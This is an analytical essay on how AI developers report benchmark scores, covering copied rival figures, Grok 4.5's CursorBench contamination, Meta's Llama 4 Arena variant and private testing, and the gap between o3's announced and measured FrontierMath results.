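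Türkoğlu accepts that copying a rival's published scores is sometimes the only option, such as when a developer can't run the rival's model. Rerunning the model isn't automatically fair, since a developer has little reason to find the settings that suit a competitor best. The sample also leaves out closed models and the least documented open ones, and it includes several 2020 research papers that were not really product launches. Its percentages therefore should not be applied to OpenAI's or Google's announcements.

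### Four coding scores in one week

In early September 2026, four companies launched models and reported scores on DeepSWE, a software-engineering benchmark run by the company DataCurve. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 67.4%, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 73.7%, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 74.1% and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 75.4%. A reader comparing these scores would conclude that Meta had the best coding model and that Anthropic was well behind.

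*The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) traces where the numbers in the launch tables came from. Meta ran Muse Spark itself and took its rivals' DeepSWE scores from DataCurve's leaderboard. Google did the same for DeepSWE, and it copied a score on a computer-use test from an announcement Anthropic had made a few days earlier. In OpenAI's table, a row for another test repeats four of Anthropic's figures in order and then adds one of Google's. Marie takes this as strong evidence of copying, and it is hard to think of another explanation.

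Marie accepts copying itself but objects that a new model may get a fresh run with the latest scaffold and the highest reasoning setting, while its rivals appear with older scores or scores at lower effort. These differences can change a score by more than the gaps between these four models.

Marie also found the same model with different scores in different companies' tables:

| Test | Model | In Anthropic's table | In Meta's table |
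|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0 (operating a computer) | Claude Opus 5 | 75.4% | 68.3% |
| AutomationBench (office workflows) | Claude Opus 5 | 26.9% | 50.3% |
| AutomationBench | GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.6% | 46.7% |

Meta's figures for Opus 5 on AutomationBench are nearly twice as high as Anthropic's, which wouldn't happen if each company had simply marked its rivals down. This looks much more like two companies using different versions or settings under one name than a consistent attempt to flatter anyone. Either way, readers can't meaningfully compare a Muse Spark score from Meta's table with an Opus score from Anthropic's.

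Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.3* (2026) compares the model with GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5, but not directly with GPT-6 or Fable 5.1, the newer models that overtook them. The omission has an innocent explanation, since GPT-6 wasn't out yet and Fable 5.1 was only days old. Meta also held back the model's highest reasoning setting for more safety testing, so on launch day customers couldn't reproduce any score that depended on it.

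Later tests by outsiders put Fable ahead of Muse Spark instead. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI agents, runs its own benchmark, CursorBench, on tasks from its users' sessions. On version 4.0, with every model at its highest effort, Fable 5.1 scored 51.8% and Muse Spark 1.3 scored 41.6%. Fable cost $17.28 per task and Muse Spark cost $2.64, so many customers might still prefer Muse Spark. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) tested models on only ten tasks, all using private company code, and ranked Fable 5.1 first with 38.8% and GPT-6 Astra second.

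The two results make it unlikely that Muse Spark was the better coding model in general. They don't show that Meta's 75.4% was wrong, since a model can be better at DeepSWE's tasks and worse at Cursor's. Sources also differ on Fable's DeepSWE score. Cursor's *Grok 4.7*, a product page for a later model, lists it as 70.0% on version 1.1 of the test, 2.6 points above the launch figure.

That page is also a better example of a questionable choice of rivals. Its table compares Grok 4.7 with Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol, although GPT-6 Astra was already out. Astra appears only in a sentence below the table, comparing its score of 1,542 points on an office-work test with Grok 4.7's 1,695. On DeepSWE, which is in the table, OpenAI's launch figure for Astra would have beaten Grok's 71.0%. Cursor may have had a good reason to leave Astra out of the table, such as a difference in settings, but it doesn't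 give one.

The same family of models provides a counterexample from August. According to Onyx Digital Intelligence's *The table was honest* (2026), a blog post whose author expected to find cherry-picking, rivals had the best score in seven of the ten rows in Grok 4.6's launch table. For each rival, xAI used the best score it could find, whether or not the rival had reported it. This rule biases the errors against xAI, though it doesn't make the settings equal.

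### Grok 4.5, CursorBench and the footnote

Cursor and SpaceXAI (xAI's name after it merged with SpaceX) trained Grok 4.5 together and released it in July 2026. The training data included trillions of tokens (pieces of text) from Cursor. It also accidentally included an earlier copy of Cursor's codebase, which gave the model an advantage on CursorBench.

Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* disclosed this in a footnote, which said that "the exact impact is unclear" and that Cursor had left CursorBench out of the launch results for this reason. *Model Drop* (2026), from the newsletter Handy AI, credited Cursor for the disclosure but also wrote that the training set had "memorized the answers". That claim goes beyond the footnote, which mentions code but not solutions.

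The score did appear elsewhere. On Cursor's leaderboard for version 3.2 of the test, Grok 4.5 at high effort has 66.7%, level with Claude Opus 5 at high effort and seventh of 53 entries. An asterisk leads to an explanation under the table. On Cursor's product page, *Grok 4.5*, a chart caption lists CursorBench among the model's results. Epoch AI takes its CursorBench results from Cursor's leaderboard. Neither the text around Cursor's chart nor Epoch AI's description of the benchmark mentions the problem.

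Outsiders can't tell how much the leak helped, but later results give a rough idea. Cursor said it had removed the data for future models. On CursorBench 4.0, Grok 4.6 scored 4.3 points below Opus 5, both at high effort, whereas Grok 4.5 had been level with Opus 5 on the older version. Some of that change probably comes from the new tasks, which spread the models out more. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had no such advantage, also fell further behind Opus 5, from 2.8 points to 4.9 at maximum effort. That leaves about two points of Grok's decline unexplained, which is small enough to be chance.

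A footnote doesn't help readers who see only the chart. Leaving the score out, as Cursor did in its launch post, keeps them from being misled even if they never learn why it is missing. An asterisk at least shows them there is something to look up, if whoever copies the number also copies the asterisk. News sites that repeated OpenAI's ARC-AGI-3 score left out its footnote.

SpaceXAI's own launch page had a comparison that needed a label more than CursorBench did. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.5* (2026) gave two sets of DeepSWE results:

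| Model | DeepSWE 1.0, each developer's own scaffold | DeepSWE 1.1, one scaffold for all |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 66.1% | 70% |
| GPT-5.5 | 64.3% | 67% |
| Grok 4.5 | 62.0% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.8% | 59% |

In the second column, the other three models each gained about three points, while Grok lost nine and fell behind Opus 4.8. Because the test version and the scaffold both changed, the table can't show which change caused these shifts. SpaceXAI published both sets of scores, but the page's opening chart used the first set, in which Grok scored higher.

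On launch day, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Grok 4.5 outperformed Opus 4.8 on several key benchmarks, according to a chart accompanying the announcement. On SpaceXAI's page, Grok beat Opus 4.8 on two of the four tests and lost on the other two, counting the two versions of DeepSWE separately. A day later, SpaceXAI added a note that competitors' figures came from their developers' system cards or from leaderboards. The company also credited Artificial Analysis with running the first set of DeepSWE results and added a fifth test, on which Grok came first.

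## Llama 4 and the testing of private variants on Chatbot Arena

Members of the public judge models' answers on Chatbot Arena, but a developer can choose which version of its model to enter. In April 2025, Meta advertised a Chatbot Arena score from a version of Llama 4 it hadn't released, so the score didn't describe the released model. Later that month, researchers reported that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on the site before the launch, which meant that a good score could be partly luck.

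### How votes become a ranking

A visitor to Chatbot Arena types a prompt and sees side-by-side answers from two models, which the site chooses and labels "Model A" and "Model B". *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) explains that the visitor votes for A, B, a tie or "both are bad", and only then learns which models wrote the answers. The site began as a project at the University of California, Berkeley, was later renamed LMArena, and is now called Arena.

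A plain win rate would be unfair to models that face strong opponents. The Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to estimate skill from one-on-one contests. Every AI model gets a rating R, and the predicted chance that A beats B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

Two models with equal ratings should each win half of their battles. A model with a 100-point lead should win 64% of the time, and one with a 20-point lead should win 53%. A fitting program finds the ratings that best match all the recorded votes. Not every pair of models has to be compared directly. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, the ratings predict that A would beat C 76% of the time. Many people call these ratings Elo scores, after the chess system that the site used at first.

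Ratings have chance error like any other score. Miller's formula gives a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points for the win rate of a model that wins half of 1,200 battles. Near 50%, each percentage point of win rate corresponds to about seven rating points, so the standard error of the rating is about 10 points.

### The model on the Arena and the model for download

Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, on April 5, 2025. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) praised Maverick's ratio of performance to cost and, in the same sentence, cited an "experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". That score ranked second, above OpenAI's GPT-4o and just below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

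According to Interconnects' *Llama 4*, a newsletter post from the time, many people soon found that the model behaved very differently on the Arena than it did elsewhere, even with Meta's recommended settings. This was because the Arena version was a different model from the Maverick that people could download. The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025) reported that Meta's fine print described the Arena version as "optimized for conversationality".

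Two days after the launch, the Arena responded in a statement, which Willison (2025) reproduced. It said that Meta's reading of its rules "did not match what we expect from model providers" and that the company should have said plainly that this version was customised to appeal to voters. The Arena also published more than 2,000 of the model's battles and promised to test the public version.

The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) found that the experimental version's answers in these battles were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. With style control, the Arena's optional adjustment for length and formatting, the model fell from second place to fifth. Presentation therefore explains part of the high rank, but by that measure voters still liked the content.

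On April 12, the downloadable version of Maverick ranked 32nd. Digital Watch's *Benchmark backlash hits Meta’s Maverick model* reports that it ranked below older rivals such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The drop looks larger by rank than by rating because, as The Decoder points out, neighbouring models often have nearly the same score.

Meta's spokesperson, Ashley Gabriel, told The Verge that "we experiment with all types of custom variants" and that this one "also performs well on LMArena". Gabriel explained why the variant existed, but not why Meta used its score to promote a different model. Ahmad Al-Dahle, then Meta's head of generative AI, denied a separate rumour that the company had trained Llama 4 on test questions, and attributed the uneven quality users saw to outside services that were still setting up the models. Setup problems could account for some of the complaints, but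 Meta itself described the two versions of Maverick as different models.

Meta disclosed the swap, and The Verge found that it wasn't explicitly against the Arena's rules. The score of 1417 accurately reflected voters' preference for the experimental model. But nobody could download that model, so the score didn't help developers decide whether to build on Llama 4.

The case came up again in January 2026, when Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* that the "results were fudged a little bit". In *Computer scientist Yann LeCun*, the interviewer, Heikkilä, adds that the team used different models for different benchmarks to get better results. This is Heikkilä's paraphrase, although many people have since repeated it as a direct quote from LeCun.

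It's unclear how much the statement adds. LeCun was senior enough to hear what had happened, but The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that LeCun had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama. LeCun was also leaving on poor terms with the new management. LeCun named no benchmarks in the interview, so the remark could refer to just the Arena swap that Meta had already disclosed or to a wider practice. It doesn't show that Meta's other numbers were wrong, and an outside rerun matched Maverick's published score on GPQA Diamond.

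### What *The Leaderboard Illusion* found

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed about 2 million Arena battles. They also sampled battles between January and March 2025 to see which companies were testing anonymous, unreleased models. They counted 27 from Meta and 10 from Google on the main leaderboard. Meta had another 16 on the leaderboard for models that handle images, for a total of 43. Reka, a small startup, had one, and academic labs had none.

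Several members of the team work at Cohere, an AI company that competes on the Arena. They say they started looking into the site after one of their models seemed to appear in too few battles. This is a reason to read their interpretations carefully, but the Arena did not dispute the count of 27 in its published reply.

Singh and colleagues suspect that private testing had been going on for some time. Google took first place on Chatbot Arena on November 14, 2024, lost it to OpenAI on November 20, and took it back with another model on November 21. They argue that a company is unlikely to develop two leading models within a week, so Google was probably testing several at once. The evidence is circumstantial, but the inference seems reasonable.

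The developer saw the private results and could withdraw any model it didn't like, so it could test many variants and put only the best one on the public leaderboard. The paper calls this a best-of-N strategy and simulates how much it helps, using a family of variants with an average rating of 1200. According to the description of the simulation, testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points, but a summary elsewhere in the text gives about 100 points for 10 variants. These figures are inconsistent, and the larger one may be left over from an earlier draft. In another simulation, a weaker family of models overtook a stronger one because only the weaker family's developer could test privately.

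The team then tried the strategy on the real site. In March 2025 they submitted Aya-Vision-8B twice under different names, without telling the Arena. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, and four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two variants of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both of which had done well in Cohere's internal tests. These scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between.

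The Arena gives each rating a range of uncertainty. If these are the usual 95% intervals, the standard error of the gap between the identical copies is about 15 points, so chance alone could easily produce a gap of 17 points. The gap of 38 points between the different variants is about 2.2 standard errors, so they probably did differ in quality, at least as judged by Arena voters. But the paper describes these as the highest and lowest scores obtained, so the gap is somewhat weaker evidence of a difference than it appears.

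The study doesn't show that Meta chose the best scorer out of its 27 variants, because no one outside Meta and the Arena could see the private scores. The conference version of the paper says that one company tested 27 variants "before making one model public at the second position". For Llama 4, this wording makes Meta look better than it should, since the model in second place was not the one Meta released to the public.

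### The best of 27 equal models

Suppose a developer tests 27 variants that all have a true rating of 1300. Each gets about 1,200 votes, so each measured rating has a chance error of 10 points. Some variants will score above 1300 and others below, and the developer publishes the highest score.

Any one variant has a 97.7% chance of scoring less than 20 points too high. The chance that all 27 do is 0.977^27, or about 54%. So there is a 46% chance that at least one of them comes out above 1320. On average, the best score is

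true rating + c_N × standard error

where c_N is the expected value of the largest of N draws from a standard bell curve. For N = 27 it is almost exactly 2.0, so the expected score is 1300 + 2.0 × 10 = 1320. The developer gains 20 points without improving anything.

The first few variants inflate the best score the most. With the same chance error, the best score is expected to be 5.6 points too high with two variants, 15.4 with ten, and 22.5 with fifty. A 20-point gain would raise a model's win rate against an equal only from 50% to 53%, which few users would notice. On the leaderboard, though, two copies of Aya-Vision-8B scored 17 points apart, and four other models ranked between them.

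This calculation assumes that the variants' errors are independent. This assumption is roughly right on the Arena, where each variant gets its own prompts and voters, but not on a fixed benchmark, where closely related models tend to get the same questions wrong. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculated that 27 related variants are equivalent to between 5 and 19 independent ones, depending on how correlated their scores are. At a correlation of 0.56, one of the values they use, the expected gain from picking the best of 27 falls from 20 points to 20 × √(1 − 0.56), or about 13.

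Real variants differ in quality, and choosing the best one is a normal part of developing a model. If a developer tests 27 variants and releases one that really is better, customers get a better product. The published score will still be somewhat too high, because the winning variant probably benefited from chance as well as quality. The table shows how the two effects combine for 27 variants with a chance error of 10 points each. "True spread" is the standard deviation of the variants' real ratings.

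| True spread | Winner's measured lead over the average variant | Real improvement | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 10 points | 28 | 14 | 14 |
| 20 points | 45 | 36 | 9 |

The more the variants differ in skill, the more of the winner's lead is real. *The Leaderboard Illusion* simulates variants that differ in skill. If their ratings had a chance error of about 10 points, roughly 85% of a 50-point gain from testing 20 variants would be real improvement. The simulation is therefore good evidence that private testing helps a developer climb the leaderboard, but not that the developer's score is 50 points too high.

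Luck is also unlikely to explain most of the difference between the two Mavericks. A fall of 30 places is far more than the four or five that a 20-point difference would account for in the Aya experiment, although models may be packed more tightly in other parts of the leaderboard. The published battles also show a visibly different style of answer. Meta had a variant that really was better at winning votes than the model it released.

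A variant can also win more votes without being better at much else. Singh and colleagues trained models on varying amounts of Arena data and tested them on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 prompts that resembles the Arena and uses an AI judge. Training on Arena data raised ArenaHard performance by up to 112% in relative terms but helped little on other tasks. Companies that test many variants also collect more of this data, because they receive the prompts that users send to their models. When the team increased its variants on the site from one to three, the share of prompts it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

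Even if every developer submits only one model, the models at the top of a leaderboard will tend to be there partly through luck. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated this effect on 14 benchmarks by repeatedly redrawing the tasks and ranking the models again. They estimated that the leader's score was too high by 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points, depending on the benchmark. To check the method, they ranked models on half of the tasks and scored them on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the leaders' scores from 2.38 points to 0.73. The method can't correct for the additional luck that comes from testing hidden variants, because it only uses the models on the public leaderboard.

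Yang and Chen asked how many privately tested variants a developer could have chosen from before a model's published lead stopped being statistically significant. They applied this to the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks downloadable models on fixed benchmarks. Of 394 leads of one model over the next, 391 were too small to be significant even without private testing. The top model's lead was significant, but by their simplest calculation it would not be if the developer had picked that model from about 20 variants.

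### The Arena's reply

The Arena answered within days. Some of its points hold up well, and others don't really address the criticism.

Chatbot Arena first responded to the criticism by saying, "We only publish the score for the model they release publicly" (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*). This rule should have stopped developers from advertising one variant's score while releasing another, but Llama 4 had broken it in practice a few weeks earlier. Willison objected that the rule does nothing about cherry-picking, because a developer can test dozens of variants and release whichever one scored highest.

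A longer reply, LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, went through the paper claim by claim.

LMArena correctly said that the claimed boost of 100 points or more came from a simulation with an arbitrary amount of variation, not from Arena data. The size of the boost depends almost entirely on how much the simulated variants differ, which the authors had to choose.

The two copies of Aya-Vision-8B had overlapping confidence intervals, so LMArena considered the gap between them to be expected statistical noise. That is correct, but it supports the paper's argument. Best-of-N selection exploits this noise, because a developer who submits the same model twice can keep the higher score. Overlapping intervals also don't always mean that a difference is due to chance. The intervals for the two Aya-Vision-32B variants overlap slightly, even though the gap between them is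 2.2 standard errors.

Votes cast after a model's release are unrelated to the luck that got the variant chosen. LMArena estimated that private testing adds about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that the effect then shrinks towards zero. The rough method above gives 14 points for the same case, so LMArena's estimate looks about right.

How quickly the effect fades depends on how many votes a model already has. At the time, the Arena listed a privately tested model once it had 2,000 votes, including those from before its release. At that point, the highest-rated of 27 equally good variants would be rated about 16 points too high. If old and new votes count equally, another 2,000 votes would halve the error to 8 points, and reducing it to 2 points would take about 13,500 new votes. A popular model may well collect that many quickly. But a launch announcement quotes the rating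 on day one, when the error is largest, and news outlets don't usually update their stories as votes come in. New votes also can't correct for a swap like Meta's unless they go to the model the company released.

According to LMArena, any developer could submit as many private variants as it liked, as long as the site had capacity, and large labs submitted more because they build more models. It said it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. This is a good answer to the charge that the site turned small companies away, but weaker evidence that they all knew what the site offered. Cohere had never tested privately before the researchers' own experiment, which presumably accounts for some of the nine.

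LMArena also denied having an unstated policy, saying its rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. The policy page from LMSYS (2024), the research group that then ran the site, does have a section on evaluating unreleased models. But in the same reply, LMArena promised that a future version would "explicitly state" that developers may test several variants. Readers of the old rules could have learned that private testing existed, but perhaps not that a company could test 27 variants at once. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* reports that the site had hosted more than 300 pre-release tests, compared with just over 400 public models, so pre-release testing was not rare.

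LMArena objected that the 112% gain was measured on ArenaHard, which, unlike the Arena, has fixed questions and no human voters. The researchers seem to have accepted this, at least in part, because their first version described the gain as one "on the arena distribution" and the conference version says it was on ArenaHard. The experiment shows that training on Arena data helps on Arena-like prompts, but it doesn't measure how many rating points a developer would gain on the real site.

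Finally, LMArena argued that any boost beyond a trivial one must come from a better model, and that helping developers find their best models is good. The table above mostly supports this for variants that differ a lot. But the argument holds only if models that win more votes are better and developers release the winner, and the experimental Maverick met neither condition very well.

The Arena was right that the paper's most striking number didn't measure inflation on the Arena's leaderboard, and the likely error from luck alone is closer to 10 or 20 points than to 100. But the main criticism still holds, because developers could choose among private results and readers of the leaderboard couldn't know how many there were.

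### The rules since then

The Arena has kept private testing and tightened the rules around it. A later version of LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* added the promised sentence about multiple variants. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the policy as updated on April 30, 2026, still lets every developer test several variants before release if the site has capacity. Each variant gets an anonymous label and normally collects at least 1,000 votes. The Arena then gives the developer the result privately and removes the variant. The developer can also withdraw it earlier.

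If a developer releases a model it tested privately, the Arena marks the model's score as preliminary until it receives enough new votes. In 2025 the Arena planned to do this only for developers that tested more than ten models in parallel, and to require 2,000 new votes. The current rule covers every privately tested model but doesn't specify a minimum number of votes. With 1,000 votes, the standard error is about 11 points, so the best of 27 equally good variants would initially score about 22 points too high.

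The new rules deal with the Llama 4 swap more directly. A developer can have a score listed on the leaderboard shortly before its model's general release, but must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the public one. The developer must also make the model public within two weeks of the score and keep it available to Arena for at least 30 days. Once Arena starts testing a public model, the developer can't stop the test or withhold the score.

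A smaller gap remains because the developer may choose the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question) for its public model. A customer who uses the same model without that prompt could get answers in a rather different style, and style affects how people vote on Arena.

The policy also doesn't require anyone to publish how many variants a developer tested or how the others scored. Willison had asked for this information in April 2025, as a footnote to any model in first place. Knowing the number of variants, a reader could at least estimate how much luck had raised the winner's score. The rejected variants' scores would be more useful, because they would show whether the winner stood out or was just the highest of 27 nearly equal results.

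## OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath: the model announced and the model sold

Meta advertised Llama 4 with the score of a model it never released, and OpenAI's o3 raised a similar problem. OpenAI announced o3's test scores in December 2024, before anyone could buy it. The o3 it released in April 2025 was a different model that used less computation. OpenAI had announced a score of over 25% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI, which created the test, measured about 10% for the released model.

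### What OpenAI announced

OpenAI presented o3 in a livestream on December 20, 2024. Willison (2024), in *Live blog*, noticed the event's title beforehand, "Early evals for OpenAI o3", and guessed correctly that there would be no new model to try. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said at the start that the company wasn't launching o3 that day. At the end, he said that a smaller model, o3-mini, was due around the end of January and that the full o3 should follow shortly after.

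Mark Chen, who led research at OpenAI, presented the benchmarks. According to the transcript in Coconote's *AI Frontier Models and Safety Testing*, Chen said that every model then available scored below 2% on FrontierMath, and that "in aggressive test time settings we're able to get over 25%". Chen didn't say how much computation those settings used, or whether o3 had tools or several attempts at each problem.

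The livestream therefore did include a warning, but it was vague and easy to leave out of summaries. Zvi Mowshowitz's roundup of reactions, *o3, Oh My*, quotes a summary by Nat McAleese of OpenAI that gives the improvement as "from 2% to 25% accuracy" and doesn't mention the settings.

OpenAI also had a much lower score, but Chen mentioned only the higher one on stage. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, wrote that the announcement of o3 contained one score of at most 10% and another of at least 25%, and that Epoch AI didn't know what the higher one meant. He was commenting on *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, a 2025 post by an employee of the European AI Office writing in a personal capacity.

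Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* (2024) explains that in OpenAI's charts for o1, the previous model, solid bars showed the score on one attempt and shaded regions showed the score from a majority vote over 64 attempts. If the FrontierMath chart followed the same convention, the 25% was a majority-vote score like the one xAI later used for Grok 3. But Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI described the result at the time as 25.2% on the first attempt. Epoch AI had no part in running the test, so neither reading is certain.

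The choice of score also affects the comparison with older models. Besiroglu said that models such as o1-preview solved about 2% of the problems on one attempt, and about 6% when they had eight attempts and only one had to succeed. If o3's lower score was its single-attempt result, the like-for-like improvement was from about 2% to at most 10%, which would still be a large jump.

### What Epoch AI measured

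OpenAI released o3 on April 16, 2025. Epoch AI published its own results two days later, and *OpenAI’s o3* (Crouse, 2025) reported that the model scored about 10% on FrontierMath. The smaller o4-mini, released the same day as o3, scored highest, at 15% to 19%. Even o3-mini ranked above o3, though the two were effectively tied.

The two tests of o3 had little in common apart from the names of the model and the benchmark. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives most of the details:

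| | OpenAI, December 2024 | Epoch AI, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Preview of o3 | Released o3 |
| Problems | 180 | 290 |
| Scaffold | OpenAI's own, unpublished | Epoch AI's own, with a tool for running Python code |
| Computation | "Aggressive", amount not disclosed | At most about 100,000 tokens per problem |
| Score | 25.2% | About 10% |

(The token limit is an inference. Epoch AI now allows a million tokens per problem, after raising the limit tenfold in November 2025.)

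By Miller's formula, the standard error is about 3.2 points for OpenAI's score and 1.8 points for Epoch AI's. The 15-point gap is about four standard errors of the difference, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI may have used a more powerful scaffold or more test-time compute, or that the gap may come from the different set of problems. The model also changed between the announcement and the release, which is another possible cause.

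### Why the problem set explains little

A score of 25.2% on 180 problems means about 45 correct answers. In April, Epoch AI used all 300 problems in FrontierMath's base set except ten that it had made public. At least 170 of OpenAI's 180 problems should therefore have been in the April test, unless Epoch AI replaced some in the meantime.

Suppose the other 120 problems were so much harder that the December system would have solved them only half as often. Its expected score on all 290 would be

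(170 × 25.2% + 120 × 12.6%) / 290 ≈ 20%

This is still twice what Epoch AI measured. To get close to 10%, we would have to assume that the system would have failed all 120 added problems and that it had solved all ten public problems. It would then have 35 correct answers out of 290, or 12%. The new problems may have lowered the score by a few points, but something else must be the main cause.

### The same gap for o3-mini

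The results for o3-mini offer some evidence about how the scaffold and the amount of computation affect scores. When OpenAI released the model on January 31, 2025, it reported that o3-mini at high reasoning effort solved over 32% of FrontierMath on the first attempt "when prompted to use a Python tool". OpenAI called the figure provisional and noted that its chart showed the model without tools. Epoch AI got 11% for the same model at the same effort setting.

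Python access can't by itself explain the threefold difference, because Epoch AI's scaffold also lets models run Python code. The problem set can't explain it either. Even with the same worst-case assumptions as before, o3-mini's 32% would become about 16%, which is well above 11%.

Glazer had seen o3-mini's written reasoning from OpenAI's high-scoring run. It was extremely long, and the model used the extra length to catch mistakes and backtrack until it found a solution it was confident in. This is the most direct evidence that test-time compute made a large difference. The scores by difficulty tier are also consistent with this, since more time to reason would plausibly help most on hard problems. OpenAI reported over 28% on the hardest tier, not far below the overall score, whereas Epoch AI found that o3-mini at medium effort did much better on the easiest tier than on the other two.

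The effects of the scaffold and the computation are difficult to separate here, because a scaffold that lets a model work for longer, or compares several attempts, also uses more computation. Whatever the causes, Glazer was "pretty sure" that the public had no way to get the higher level of performance out of o3-mini.

Epoch AI's 10% score for the released o3 comes from one reasonable setup that outsiders could use, and a customer willing to pay for longer runs might have got more. Epoch AI raised its token limit in November 2025 because models increasingly ran into it.

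### A second measurement on ARC-AGI

ARC Prize tested both versions of o3 itself. Its first benchmark, ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles with coloured grids. The model sees a few examples of a grid before and after some change, works out the rule, and applies it to a new grid. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports the results for the December preview, and ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) those for the released model, on a set of 100 semi-private puzzles:

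| Version of o3 | Setting | Score | Estimated cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| December preview | 6 attempts | 75.7% | $26 |
| December preview | 1,024 attempts | 87.5% | $4,560 |
| Released | Low effort | 41% | $1.22 (on ARC-AGI-2) |
| Released | Medium effort | 53% | $2.52 (on ARC-AGI-2) |

The released model at medium effort scored about 23 points below even the cheaper preview run. It answered only 93 of the 100 puzzles, and ARC Prize counted the other seven as wrong. Solving all seven would have raised its score to 60%, still well below that preview run.

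The comparison has no reliable result for the released model at high effort, where most requests failed or timed out. The model answered 37 of the 100 puzzles and got 82% of those right, but ARC Prize warned against using this figure because the answers to easier puzzles tended to come back first. At high effort, the released model might have closed some of the gap.

ARC Prize gives the released model's costs only for ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of puzzles on which neither setting reached 3%. The preview never had a retail price, so ARC Prize has estimated its cost from the prices of other models and revised the estimate twice. In spring 2025, when the estimate was based on the price of o1-pro, Tom's Guide put it in a headline, *OpenAI's smartest model could cost up to $30,000 per task*. The current estimates use the price of o3-pro, a later product.

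Token counts don't depend on prices. In the cheaper preview run, o3 used 33.5 million tokens on 100 puzzles, or 335,000 per puzzle, more than three times what Epoch AI seems to have allowed for a FrontierMath problem in April. In the expensive run, it used 57 million per puzzle. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, calculated that this came to about 43 million words, roughly the length of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*.

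ARC Prize also has the best evidence for the remaining explanation, that the scores came from different checkpoints. OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different model from the preview ARC Prize had tested in December. The released model could process images, and OpenAI had tuned it for chat and other products. OpenAI also said that the released model didn't offer the preview's level of test-time compute. Rhythm Garg, an OpenAI researcher, had said in December that the company used one model for all its o3 evaluations, so the FrontierMath score presumably came from the same preview.

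OpenAI trained the preview on 75% of ARC-AGI's public training puzzles but didn't train the released model on them directly, a difference that applies only to ARC-AGI. Those puzzles are meant for training, so this wasn't cheating, but it may have widened the ARC-AGI gap. The ARC-AGI results confirm that the preview was much stronger than the released model at the settings tested, but they don't show how much of the FrontierMath gap came from the model and how much from the computation.

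In December, the public got much more detail about o3's ARC-AGI results than about its FrontierMath result. ARC Prize's president announced both ARC-AGI scores on the livestream, labelling one "low compute" and the other "high compute", and the foundation published the number of attempts and tokens behind each. If the same details had been published for FrontierMath, readers could have seen then that the 25% score might not carry over to a product.

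### OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath

A separate dispute concerned who controlled the test. Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath in November 2024 as a benchmark of unpublished problems written by more than 60 mathematicians. Epoch asked them to keep the problems off email and shared online editors. The first four versions of its paper didn't mention OpenAI, but the fifth, posted on the day of the o3 livestream, acknowledged OpenAI's support.

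In January 2025, the post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* drew wider attention to this line and reported that many contributors hadn't known about the funding. Besiroglu apologised in the comments, and Fortune (2025) called the affair "a bit of a benchmarking scandal".

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had all the problems and solutions except those in a planned holdout set of 50, for which it would receive only the problems. Epoch AI could test any model and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's involvement. The contract allowed Epoch AI to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, but Epoch AI admitted that it hadn't done this systematically.

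The worry was that OpenAI could have trained o3 on the answers. Besiroglu said OpenAI had agreed not to, but only verbally. Some commenters replied that a company can benefit from a test without training on it, by trying many experimental models on the problems and continuing with whichever does best. McAleese denied this too, writing that FrontierMath had played no part in OpenAI's decisions while developing o1 and o3. No outsider could check at the time, because Epoch AI was still building the holdout set. Glazer believed the score was genuine, but The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that he said Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it until it had run its own test on the holdout problems.

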